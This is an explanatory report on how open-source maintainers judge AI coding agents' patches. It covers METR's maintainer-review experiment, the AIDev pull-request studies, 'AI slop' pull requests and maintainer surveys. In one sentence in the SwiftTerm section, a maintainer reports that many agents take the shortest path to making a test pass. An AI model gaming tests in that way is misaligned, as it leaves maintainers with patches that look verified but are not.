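Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the experiment cannot show how often two maintainers would have agreed. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured such disagreement at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. Their patches were for bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that monitor a running program for errors such as reading memory before anything has been stored there.

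Three of the researchers each studied five bugs and the human fixes for them, and each wrote a rubric listing what a valid fix had to do. They then separately marked 52 test-passing patches as valid or invalid. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters each accepted half of the patches, a kappa of 0.31 would mean they agreed on about 65% of them, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers disagreed about what had caused the bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and which requirements beyond correct behaviour should count. Sometimes a rater had misunderstood the code.

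The raters then swapped rubrics. When two of them used the same rubric, their kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one rater judged the patches by their own rubric and by a colleague's, the two sets of verdicts agreed only at 0.35 to 0.49. The verdicts therefore depended more on the rubric than on who was applying it. Three new raters, using rubrics that the original raters had agreed on, reached a kappa of 0.66.

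In a larger round, three raters who shared a rubric still disagreed on 34 of 115 test-passing patches. On 15 of the 34, somebody had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, and on eight the rubric was unclear. Nine disputes were about unnecessary changes, and only two were about whether the code was correct. After discussion, the raters accepted 44 of the 115 patches (38%). METR's maintainers accepted a similar share of test-passing patches (40%), but the bugs, agents and standards were so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

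Shi and colleagues had not written the code that the patches changed, and maintainers of a single project probably agree more often than their raters did. Still, the Google results make the 68% less surprising. The people who merged the golden patches and those who reviewed them for the experiment had no shared list of requirements for each issue.

In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of Azul, which makes a Java platform, said that refusals over code quality probably came down to the maintainer's opinion. Opinion clearly plays a part, but the baseline of human patches accounts for maintainers who are hard to please, since they should reject human patches too. Maintainers could still bias the comparison if they recognise AI-written code by its style and mark it down for that reason. METR acknowledges that reviewers may have been able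 to guess where some patches came from.

### Why the maintainers refused patches

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose from three reasons: it did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Some rejections had no recorded reason. The table shows how the mix of reasons changed across models, in order of release.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What the maintainers' verdicts showed |
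|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The fewest patches to review |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptances than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more refusals over core functionality |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptances than for 3.7 Sonnet; many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

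GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost level on the tests. The difference between them became visible only when maintainers read the code.

Patches rejected over core functionality or broken code have bugs that the tests missed, while rejections over quality mostly concern unwritten requirements. Maintainers gave only the main reason for each rejection, so a patch with both a bug and poor style may be counted only as a bug. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*, which rejected about a fifth of previously passing patches, provide a rough check on the proportions. Maintainers rejected more than 40% even after the adjustment, so if the *SWE-ABS* rate held for these five models too, missed bugs would account for at most about half of the adjusted rejections.

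The researchers also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. For GPT-5, it was 39 minutes by the tests and 2 minutes by the maintainers. These figures are less certain than the acceptance rates, because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for how long its tasks take people and few of its tasks are very short or very long.

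### One attempt, old issues and four maintainers

The agents had one attempt each and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors normally get to revise their work before a project merges it. The baseline therefore shows how strict the reviewers were. The experiment did not measure how well people do on a first attempt. Many of the agents' patches might have become mergeable after one round of comments. METR says it is not claiming that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks that better prompts and agent setups could fix many of the quality problems. Its claim is that we can't assume a model that gets 60% on SWE-bench Verified would resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

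The age of the issues could bias the result in either direction. A maintainer might recognise a golden patch that the project merged years ago and approve it for that reason, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. If models memorised golden patches during training, the gap would be too small. If a project's standards have tightened since then, human and agent patches should both be rejected more often, and the adjustment would correct for most of that.

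The small number of maintainers is a more serious problem. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed for pytest, so there is no way to tell whether the project or the maintainer is unusually strict. All three gaps are large compared with their standard errors, so the finding that a gap exists doesn't depend on any one reviewer. But an average over four people is a weak basis for predicting what a fifth would do.

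Each maintainer also saw several patches for the same issue and might have become harsher or more lenient while reviewing them. The researchers tested for this and found no sign of it.

Both experiments used small samples, but their results are compatible. If maintainers accept 40% of test-passing patches, they would reject four in a row about 13% of the time. The 2025 trial also set much bigger tasks. Its human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the golden patches in the later experiment.

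### Were merge rates improving?

Test scores and acceptance rates both rose from the oldest model to the newest. On METR's fitted lines, test scores rose faster by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5. For scikit-learn alone, the gap between test scores and acceptance rates narrowed over time. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise in acceptance weak.

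The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argued that the same five acceptance rates showed no rise since early 2025. Its author compared a straight line sloping upward, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line by fitting each to four of the models and testing how well it predicted the one left out. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, followed by the step at 0.0117 and the slope at 0.0129. The author concluded that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

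The data cannot support that conclusion. The square roots of the three scores give typical errors of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the flat line beat the slope by less than 1.5 points. With 95 issues per model, each raw acceptance rate has a sampling error of about 4 points. The flat line also beat the step, which would mean that nothing had improved since mid-2024. But the author thinks the chart may show a jump around the end of 2024, and the maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet. With so few data points, this method tends to favour the simplest description whether or not it is true.

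Three of the last four models on the chart are from Anthropic and one is from OpenAI, so GPT-5's low acceptance rate may reflect a difference between the companies' models rather than a change over time. Accept-or-refuse verdicts also miss some kinds of progress. Claude Opus 4 gained few acceptances over 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches had only quality problems where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. The post's author concedes that later models may be another step up, and says nobody has measured their merge rates as carefully.

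### Newer models

METR appears not to have run a second round of maintainer review. Its *Notes*, a running list of the organisation's shorter pieces, lists none up to mid-November 2026. The newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, and several generations of models have come out since.

The closest follow-up on newer models, *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), used two code-analysis tools instead of human reviewers. It compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and an older DeepSeek model with a newer one, both close in age to their Claude counterparts. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the newer Claude model solved 133 tasks against 108 for the older one, and the newer DeepSeek model solved 133 against 79. On tasks that both models in a pair had solved, the tools found no consistent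 improvement in quality, and one of them, CodeQL, found no difference between the two patches for most tasks. A maintainer might still prefer the newer patches, because such tools look for known risky patterns and overly complex code and would not have flagged the agent's failure to use `numGraphemeClusters`.

Other evidence suggests that agents became more useful in this period. Both of METR's reports offer the gap between tests and review as a partial explanation for an earlier finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools in early 2025. METR (2026) now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it does not trust its new measurements, partly because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI.

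Anyone repeating the experiment would need different tasks or a new set of runs. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and it substantially upgraded its agent setup in February 2026, after producing the patches that the maintainers reviewed. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tested 2026 models against maintainers' standards, but software applied criteria that the maintainers had written in advance.

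## What the record of real pull requests shows

Outside an experiment like METR's, a maintainer can also ask for changes, finish the patch themselves, or never look at it. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, keeps a public record of what happened to each pull request, including those that agents wrote.

### The AIDev dataset

Many studies of this record use the same dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025, written by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers recognise an agent's work by its account name, by labels that the agent's platform adds, or by information attached to the commits, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The dataset misses agent-written code that developers paste in and submit as their own.

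Most studies use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). For these pull requests, AIDev also includes the discussion, comments on particular lines, later commits and a log of events. Some studies use fewer pull requests because they require more stars. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the first version of the dataset, whose subset of repositories with at least 500 stars had only 7,122 pull requests.

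*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests by the time of collection. The rate was 82.6% for Codex and 43.0% for Copilot. Codex wrote about two-thirds of the subset, so any overall figure mostly describes Codex. Merge rates also varied by task, from 84% for documentation changes to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

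These rates look much better than the one METR found, where maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. Codex's pull requests even seem to be merged more often than people's. Leaving out pull requests that are still open, *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a merge rate of 85.8% for Codex, against 82.6% for human contributors to popular repositories. But a merge on GitHub often involves no independent reviewer, and nobody knows how many failed attempts developers discarded before opening a pull request.

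### How researchers label a rejection

Researchers count a pull request as rejected if somebody closed it without merging it. To find out why, they read the discussion and the test results and choose one main reason from a list, adding new reasons as they find them. Usually two people label at least some of the same cases to measure their agreement.

In the study by Ehsani and colleagues, two readers first labelled 50 rejected pull requests and reached a kappa of only 0.55. They discussed their disagreements, revised the list of labels and labelled 50 more, which brought kappa to 0.91 across all 100. Each reader then labelled another 250 alone, for a total of 600.

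High agreement within a team does not mean that another team would get the same results. Two teams studied bug fixes from AIDev that projects had closed without merging. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found no clear reason for 49.3% of their 306 cases and attributed 5.9% to another patch replacing the agent's. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found that another pull request had resolved the issue in 22.1% of their 326 cases, while only 8.6% had no explanation or no review.

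Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex because they could not tell how much it had contributed to each fix, but this exclusion does not explain the difference. Without Codex, Alam and colleagues' figures would be about 27% for issues resolved elsewhere and 10% for cases with no explanation or review. A more likely cause is that Alam and colleagues followed the links to related issues and checked whether another patch had closed them, which may have recovered reasons that nobody had written in the pull request.

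### Silence, duplicates and failed tests

Of the 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 38 had disappeared from GitHub. The other 562 break down as follows:

- 228 had no meaningful human review before somebody, or an automatic rule, closed them;
- 142 duplicated another pull request;
- 99 failed the project's tests or build;
- 34 were incorrect or incomplete;
- 24 added something the maintainers did not want;
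- 35 had other problems, such as an agent ignoring a reviewer's instructions or a contributor not signing a licence agreement.

A duplicate isn't necessarily wasted work. In one case, the maintainers closed an agent's pull request because a larger one had combined all the related changes. Some of the 35 were never meant to be merged, including one with "testing DO NOT MERGE" in its title.

Abujadallah and colleagues examined 306 bug fixes. The most common identifiable reason for failure was inactivity, with 53 cases. Another 26 failed because the agent stopped working or reached a usage limit, 21 because they did not pass automated checks, and 17 because the fix was incorrect. Eight took an approach the maintainers did not choose, and one broke compatibility.

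The comparison by Nakashima and colleagues covers 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of them, nobody gave an explicit reason. The figure was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so maintainers often reject people's pull requests without explanation too. Among agents, it ranged from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6% for Codex and Cursor. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections, partly because Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without a response.

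Nakashima and colleagues also list seven reasons found only in agents' pull requests, such as excessive size. The evidence for a real difference is weak. Eight of the 545 agent pull requests were too large, and if human pull requests were too large at the same rate, a sample of 109 would contain none about a fifth of the time.

Rejections without a visible reason are less common among pull requests that people commented on, but they still occur. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests with human comments, all from projects with at least 500 stars. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work, and 31.2% to workflow causes, including duplicates and inactivity. The other 33.1% had no visible rationale.

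### How many rejections concern unwritten requirements

Two other studies use categories closer to reviewers' requirements. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) labelled 219 rejected security changes from AIDev.

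None of the studies has a single category for unwritten requirements, so the last column of the table adds up the categories that could contain them: style, design, size, complexity, compatibility, licensing, and changes that the project did not want or saw no value in. For the study by Alam and colleagues, the column shows fixes that maintainers turned down after review. The column leaves out categories that mix such objections with bugs or failed tests. The table also omits smaller categories, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

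| Study | Rejected pull requests | No reason or no review | Duplicate or inactive | Failed tests or build | Possibly an unwritten requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 5% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | 23% | 7% | 3% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 9% | 31% | 20% | 5% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents only | 545 | 69% | 17% | No category | 4% |
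| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64% | 14% | No category | 9% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 | 39% | 17% | 4% | 17% |

By this count, unwritten requirements account for between 3% and 17% of all rejections, or between 5% and 28% of those with a known reason. Five of the six studies sampled the same dataset, so they do not independently confirm one another.

The count may be too high in one way, because a maintainer who doesn't want a feature might not object to how the agent wrote it. In other ways it is probably too low. As in METR's experiment, each pull request gets only one main reason, so a failed test can hide a style fault. Automated checks often include a linter, so some of the "failed tests" may be style violations. Ehsani and colleagues also classified a request for smaller pull requests under unwanted features, although the objection was about scope.

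The categories a study uses also affect its results. Rabbi and colleagues added one for code style, which accounted for 3.7% of the rejections they studied, and one for failed or insufficient tests, which accounted for 4.1%. Most of the other lists have no category for style. Security changes may also get stricter reviews than other changes, so the 17% might not apply to other kinds of changes.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which code that did not work was also the main problem among rejected pull requests with review comments. Most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines.

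### Faults that people repair before merging

Unwritten requirements are much easier to find in merged pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues collected 567 pull requests from early 2025 whose descriptions contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". They matched these with 567 pull requests without the phrase, made by the same developers in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the pull requests with the phrase and 91.0% of those without it.

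In the Claude Code group, 261 of the 475 merged pull requests consisted of a single commit. The other 214 had later commits, which the researchers read and classified. A pull request could need several kinds of revision:

| Revision | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 27.1% |
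| Code style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |

In one case Claude Code had repeated the same start-up steps in several parts of a program, and a reviewer moved them into one shared module. Another revision removed unused imports and put the rest in the project's standard order. A third deleted installation instructions that the agent's change had made obsolete. The bug fixes often dealt with errors that the agent's code had reported as warnings when the program should have stopped.

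The 27.1% corresponds to 58 merged pull requests that somebody refactored. Only three of the 92 rejected pull requests were turned down for poor design or needless complexity. Fifty merged pull requests received style corrections, and none of the rejected ones was recorded as rejected for style. Many rejections had no explanation, but these counts still suggest that people usually fix design and style problems when they want the change.

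Some of these revisions may not have been responses to a reviewer, because Watanabe and colleagues counted every commit after the first as a revision, which could include work the author had planned from the start. Claude helped write some of the later commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. In the comparison group, 58.5% of the merged pull requests had a single commit, against 54.9% for Claude Code. The difference was not statistically significant, so these figures do not show that AI-written code needs more repair.

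Peralta and colleagues used a narrower definition and found less revision. Reviewers were explicitly involved in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. In half of those, the reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised the patch; in the other half, the reviewer added commits. Reviewers commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks, or project conventions, and less often with the core of the change. They were involved in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167.

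### Comments on merged and rejected pull requests

If reviewers tend to repair certain faults, they should mention those faults at least as often in merged pull requests as in unmerged ones. Haider and Zimmermann (2026) tested this in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*. They took AIDev's 19,450 comments on particular lines of code, from 3,177 pull requests, and had a language model sort them into 12 themes. The model chose the same theme as a person for 79% of the 571 comments that both had labelled.

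The largest share of comments, 38.5%, was about whether the code did the right thing and how it did it. Refactoring made up 14%, documentation 11.4% and style 10.3%. About 5% concerned tests.

The researchers then compared 2,035 merged pull requests with 483 rejected ones:

| Theme | Merged | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, share of comments | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Style, share of comments | 10.6% | 8.9% |
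| Tests, share of comments | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Documentation as the main theme of a pull request | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| Security as the main theme | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Build and configuration as the main theme | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Haider and Zimmermann conclude that reviewers will spend time on documentation and style once they think the core logic is sound. Problems with tests, security or the build are more likely to block a merge. This fits Google's advice not to hold up a good change over minor points.

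The documentation result could also arise because the two groups contain different kinds of work. Projects merge documentation changes more often than any other kind, and reviewers of those changes are likely to comment on documentation. The comparison does not adjust for this. The differences in style and tests are also small, under two percentage points, and might disappear after correcting for the number of themes tested or for the model's labelling errors. The results are better evidence that documentation and style comments seldom stop a merge than that they make one more likely.

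A patch with missing documentation or an ignored naming rule could be refused in METR's one-attempt experiment, but on GitHub it might get a comment, a second commit and a merge. METR's rejection rate and the small number of recorded rejections over style can therefore both be right. Somebody still has to repair the patch, though, and a merge rate doesn't measure that work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

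### Pull requests that maintainers call "AI slop"

AIDev ends in August 2025. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) followed a different group of pull requests up to the end of July 2026. "AI slop" is a disparaging term for low-quality AI output produced in bulk. They searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar phrase, then removed 173 false matches by hand, leaving 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

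Before September 2025, the count of pull requests labelled this way never exceeded five a month. It rose to 13 that September, 50 in October, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed about level, with 327 in June and 335 in July. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the term, but the count also omits such pull requests when maintainers close them without labelling them.

Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. Half of those closed without a merge were closed within about six and a half hours. The merge rate is low almost by definition, because a maintainer who calls a pull request slop has usually decided against it. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often AI-written pull requests in general are merged.

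The slop pull requests were not unusually large. The median one changed 37 lines in two files. Raskin and colleagues compared this with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, where the median was also two files and projects merged 84.7% of the requests. Two-thirds of the slop pull requests linked to an existing issue, and in 13.9% the contributor disclosed at the outset that AI had helped.

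The table lists the ten most common entries for maintainers' reasons, and some pull requests have more than one. The last column excludes `transformers`, a machine-learning library, and `click`, a Python tool for building command-line programs, which together account for about 42% of the cases.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
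| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke the contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate | 76 | 48 |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests had no stated reason, but in their own count the share is about a quarter, or nearer a tenth without the two largest projects. That share is lower than in most of the AIDev studies.

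Unwritten requirements are also more visible in real pull requests. The broken guidelines included rules on coding style and commit messages, and maintainers objected to the size of a change in 37 cases. But several common reasons for rejection, such as a ban on AI code, have nothing to do with the quality of the patch. A maintainer who closes a pull request because it looks AI-generated may not have checked whether it works.

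### Merges without an independent reviewer

The person who asks an agent for a patch often has the authority to merge it. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same user submitted and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), developers with a public connection to the repository merged 97% of their merged pull requests themselves, and those without one merged 94%.

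Such merges show that the author found the patch acceptable, but not that a second person would have. They also make merge rates a poor measure of whether newer models write better patches. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models*, developers who were about to switch to a newer model already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, most of them within an hour. Their merge rate hardly changed when the share of pull requests naming Fable 5, a Claude model, later fell from 82% to under 1% and then rose to about 30%. A better model would have had trouble raising a rate that was already so high.

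Projects seem to choose which patches to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactoring and 25% of their bug fixes. For human work, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The share of repositories that merged all their agent pull requests unreviewed fell steadily over the study period.

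Skipping review can let hidden faults into a project. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, a tool that looks for known security weaknesses, on 675 security-related agent pull requests. It raised new alerts for 104 of them, and projects merged many of the flagged ones, though some of the alerts may be false.

### Patches that never reach the record

Developers who run an agent on their own computer choose which of its patches to submit. They can throw away three bad attempts and open a pull request with the fourth, perhaps after editing it, and only the fourth appears on GitHub. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, Copilot opens the pull request itself, so more of its failures become public. This difference could explain part of the gap between Copilot's merge rate and Codex's, and it makes a ranking of agents by merge rate unreliable.

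The studies also mix patches that passed the tests with patches that failed them, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of test-passing patches that maintainers reject, as METR's experiment can. AIDev has no independent judgment of pull requests that their authors merged themselves, and its agents are from 2025.

A larger sample would not reveal the reasons for unexplained rejections. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers may be too tired to comment after handling many poor pull requests, may have agreed not to reply to them, or may have discussed them privately. In each case, the GitHub record would look the same as if a maintainer had read the patch closely and disliked its design.

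## What maintainers say they want

Maintainers often close a pull request without giving a reason, as they did with many of those in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. Some explain their reasons in blog posts, surveys and contribution policies, where they write more about the person who sent the patch than about naming or documentation. Even when the code is clean, they want to know that somebody needs the change, and that the contributor understands it, can answer questions about it and will fix it if it breaks.

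### Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, the part of a database system that plans and runs queries. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

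Lamb still sees plenty of "correct" AI-generated code that tackles the wrong problem, fixes something that bothers nobody, or treats a symptom instead of its cause. SWE-bench can't reproduce the second fault because its tasks all come from issues that a project chose to fix. Lamb adds that all three faults are common in patches written entirely by people.

One of his examples concerns subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Several contributors sent patches that each added a special case to make some new query work, but each patch also introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and began designing for the general case. Any one of the patches could have seemed reasonable to somebody looking at a single failing query.

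Lamb used to think he owed every contributor a review, because opening a pull request took substantial effort, which he saw as commitment to the project. A short prompt can now produce a long patch, so he can infer little from it about the person who sent it. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he complains that his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. He can revise AI-generated code with a model himself, and doing it through a "meat proxy", a person who only relays messages, adds work.

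He now plans to prioritise pull requests from people who use the software, because users can tell which changes are useful and have a reason to keep revising. He also favours previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts that are over a year old and have a reasonable history.

DataFusion has changed its rules too. A draft of its first AI guidelines, which Lamb discussed on GitHub (as alamb), required authors to understand a patch's core ideas from end to end and to point out what they were unsure of. Under its current *Contributor guide*, the project welcomes AI-assisted work with "meaningful, task-specific human supervision" but refuses contributions from fully autonomous agents. People without write access may have only three non-draft pull requests open at a time. Lamb says this limit makes contributors choose the ones that matter most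 to them and explain why. The maintainers also use a script to identify unusually prolific authors, and they close those authors' pull requests sooner if the authors ignore questions.

Requirements on contributors can also improve the code. Lamb asked one contributor to read the comments in their own patch and explain them in their own words. After a few rounds, the patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another patch went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 after he asked for a clearer demonstration of what it changed.

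### SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, is more welcoming. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old library for terminal emulators, the windows in which people type text commands. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way.

One library maintainer says the first AI-written fixes he saw, in other people's copies of the library, dealt with symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, he says, AI fixes have begun "landing in the right ballpark". Users who would once have sent only a bug report now send a patch with it, and he is grateful for that.

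The patches often need more work, because many agents still take the shortest path to making a test pass. De Icaza therefore runs AI review tools from two companies on each patch before he reads it line by line. He says the tools routinely find design flaws and accidental changes to the library's public interface. He passes the findings on to the contributor, or finishes an important fix himself if the contributor has disappeared.

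De Icaza has also met contributors who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces, and he finds them as infuriating as Lamb does. But he believes every pull request represents a problem that a real user ran into. Lamb can't assume that, since some accounts in his queue have submitted more than 500 pull requests. Both men value patches from users, but de Icaza seems to receive a much higher proportion of them. He acknowledges that his way of reviewing would be hard to scale up in projects where a handful of maintainers are already overstretched.

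His view that patches have improved rests on one library, and he doesn't give a merge rate. A similar change occurred at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In 2025 its lead developer described the project as overwhelmed by AI slop in security reports, but by April 2026 he said the slop had stopped and good AI-assisted reports were increasing (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Better models may not be the whole explanation, because curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, which removed one reason to send bad ones.

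### The Linux Foundation survey

In October 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. It asked how generative AI had affected the number of contributions, review time, project policies and respondents' own productivity. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those at large projects, had seen contributions grow. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop, or 31% at large projects. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% figure combines the guesses of 111 people.

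At projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said reviews now took longer. Their most common concern was burnout (63%), just ahead of the quality of contributions (60%).

Contributors described their own work more favourably. Zorz reports that six in ten said they went through AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it. A quarter of pull requests could still be slop if a few people send most of it, as Lamb's experience suggests. Careless contributors may also have ignored the survey or exaggerated how careful they are.

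### What reviewers want before they start reading

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked more directly what a contributor has to provide. It surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with experience of code review, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were largely AI-written. In one set of questions, respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation once it had passed its automated checks, first for a person's change and then for an AI-generated one. The table gives the share who chose "likely" or "very likely" for five of the eight kinds of change.

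| Kind of change | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for refactoring, where reviewers rely partly on the author's word that untested behaviour hasn't changed. The differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about people always came first and the AI version emphasised human explanation more. The researchers treat them as upper bounds.

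Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written pull request, 66.5% of respondents wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description or statement of intent, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%), followed by very large undivided changes and missing tests (51.0% each).

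The researchers also asked what made an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible. A professional response to the first feedback was highly influential for 82.4%, and evidence of testing for 81.2%, but an active GitHub profile for only 23.4%. Lamb gives established accounts more weight, but he has to choose which pull requests to look at before a newcomer has any feedback to respond to.

### Who writes and who answers

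These accounts show that some maintainers judge the contributor as well as the code. The accounts also give reasons that the GitHub record leaves out, but they cannot show how often those reasons lead to a rejection. Lamb, for instance, doesn't say how many of the patches in his queue solved the wrong problem. Maintainers with manageable queues also have less reason to write about them.

The surveys have a similar weakness, because people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The Linux Foundation recruited people through its newsletters, social media and partners, including the survey's sponsor, Red Hat, and offered respondents a discount on its training courses. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* recruited from a list of public email addresses for 3,873 developers and advertised on LinkedIn. If every developer on the list was emailed and all 239 respondents came from those emails,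 only about 6% took part.

People may also describe themselves as more patient than they are. When asked about suspected low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers, only 12.6% of respondents said they would close those that looked like unmodified AI output. Yet projects' written policies most often deal with slop by closing pull requests aggressively. The researchers suggest that respondents may have given the answer that sounded better, or that projects with long queues adopt harsher rules than individual reviewers would choose.

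### Written policies on AI contributions

A policy publicly commits a project to a rule, so it is stronger evidence of what maintainers require than a survey answer, although maintainers may not enforce it consistently. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classifies 281 AI policies, of which 245 came from a search of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and the other 36 from well-known projects and organisations.

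Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 43.4% make the contributor accountable for it. Of the 119 people who answered the Linux Foundation survey's question on policy, 35% said their project formally permitted AI, 10% said it banned AI, and the rest said it had no policy yet.

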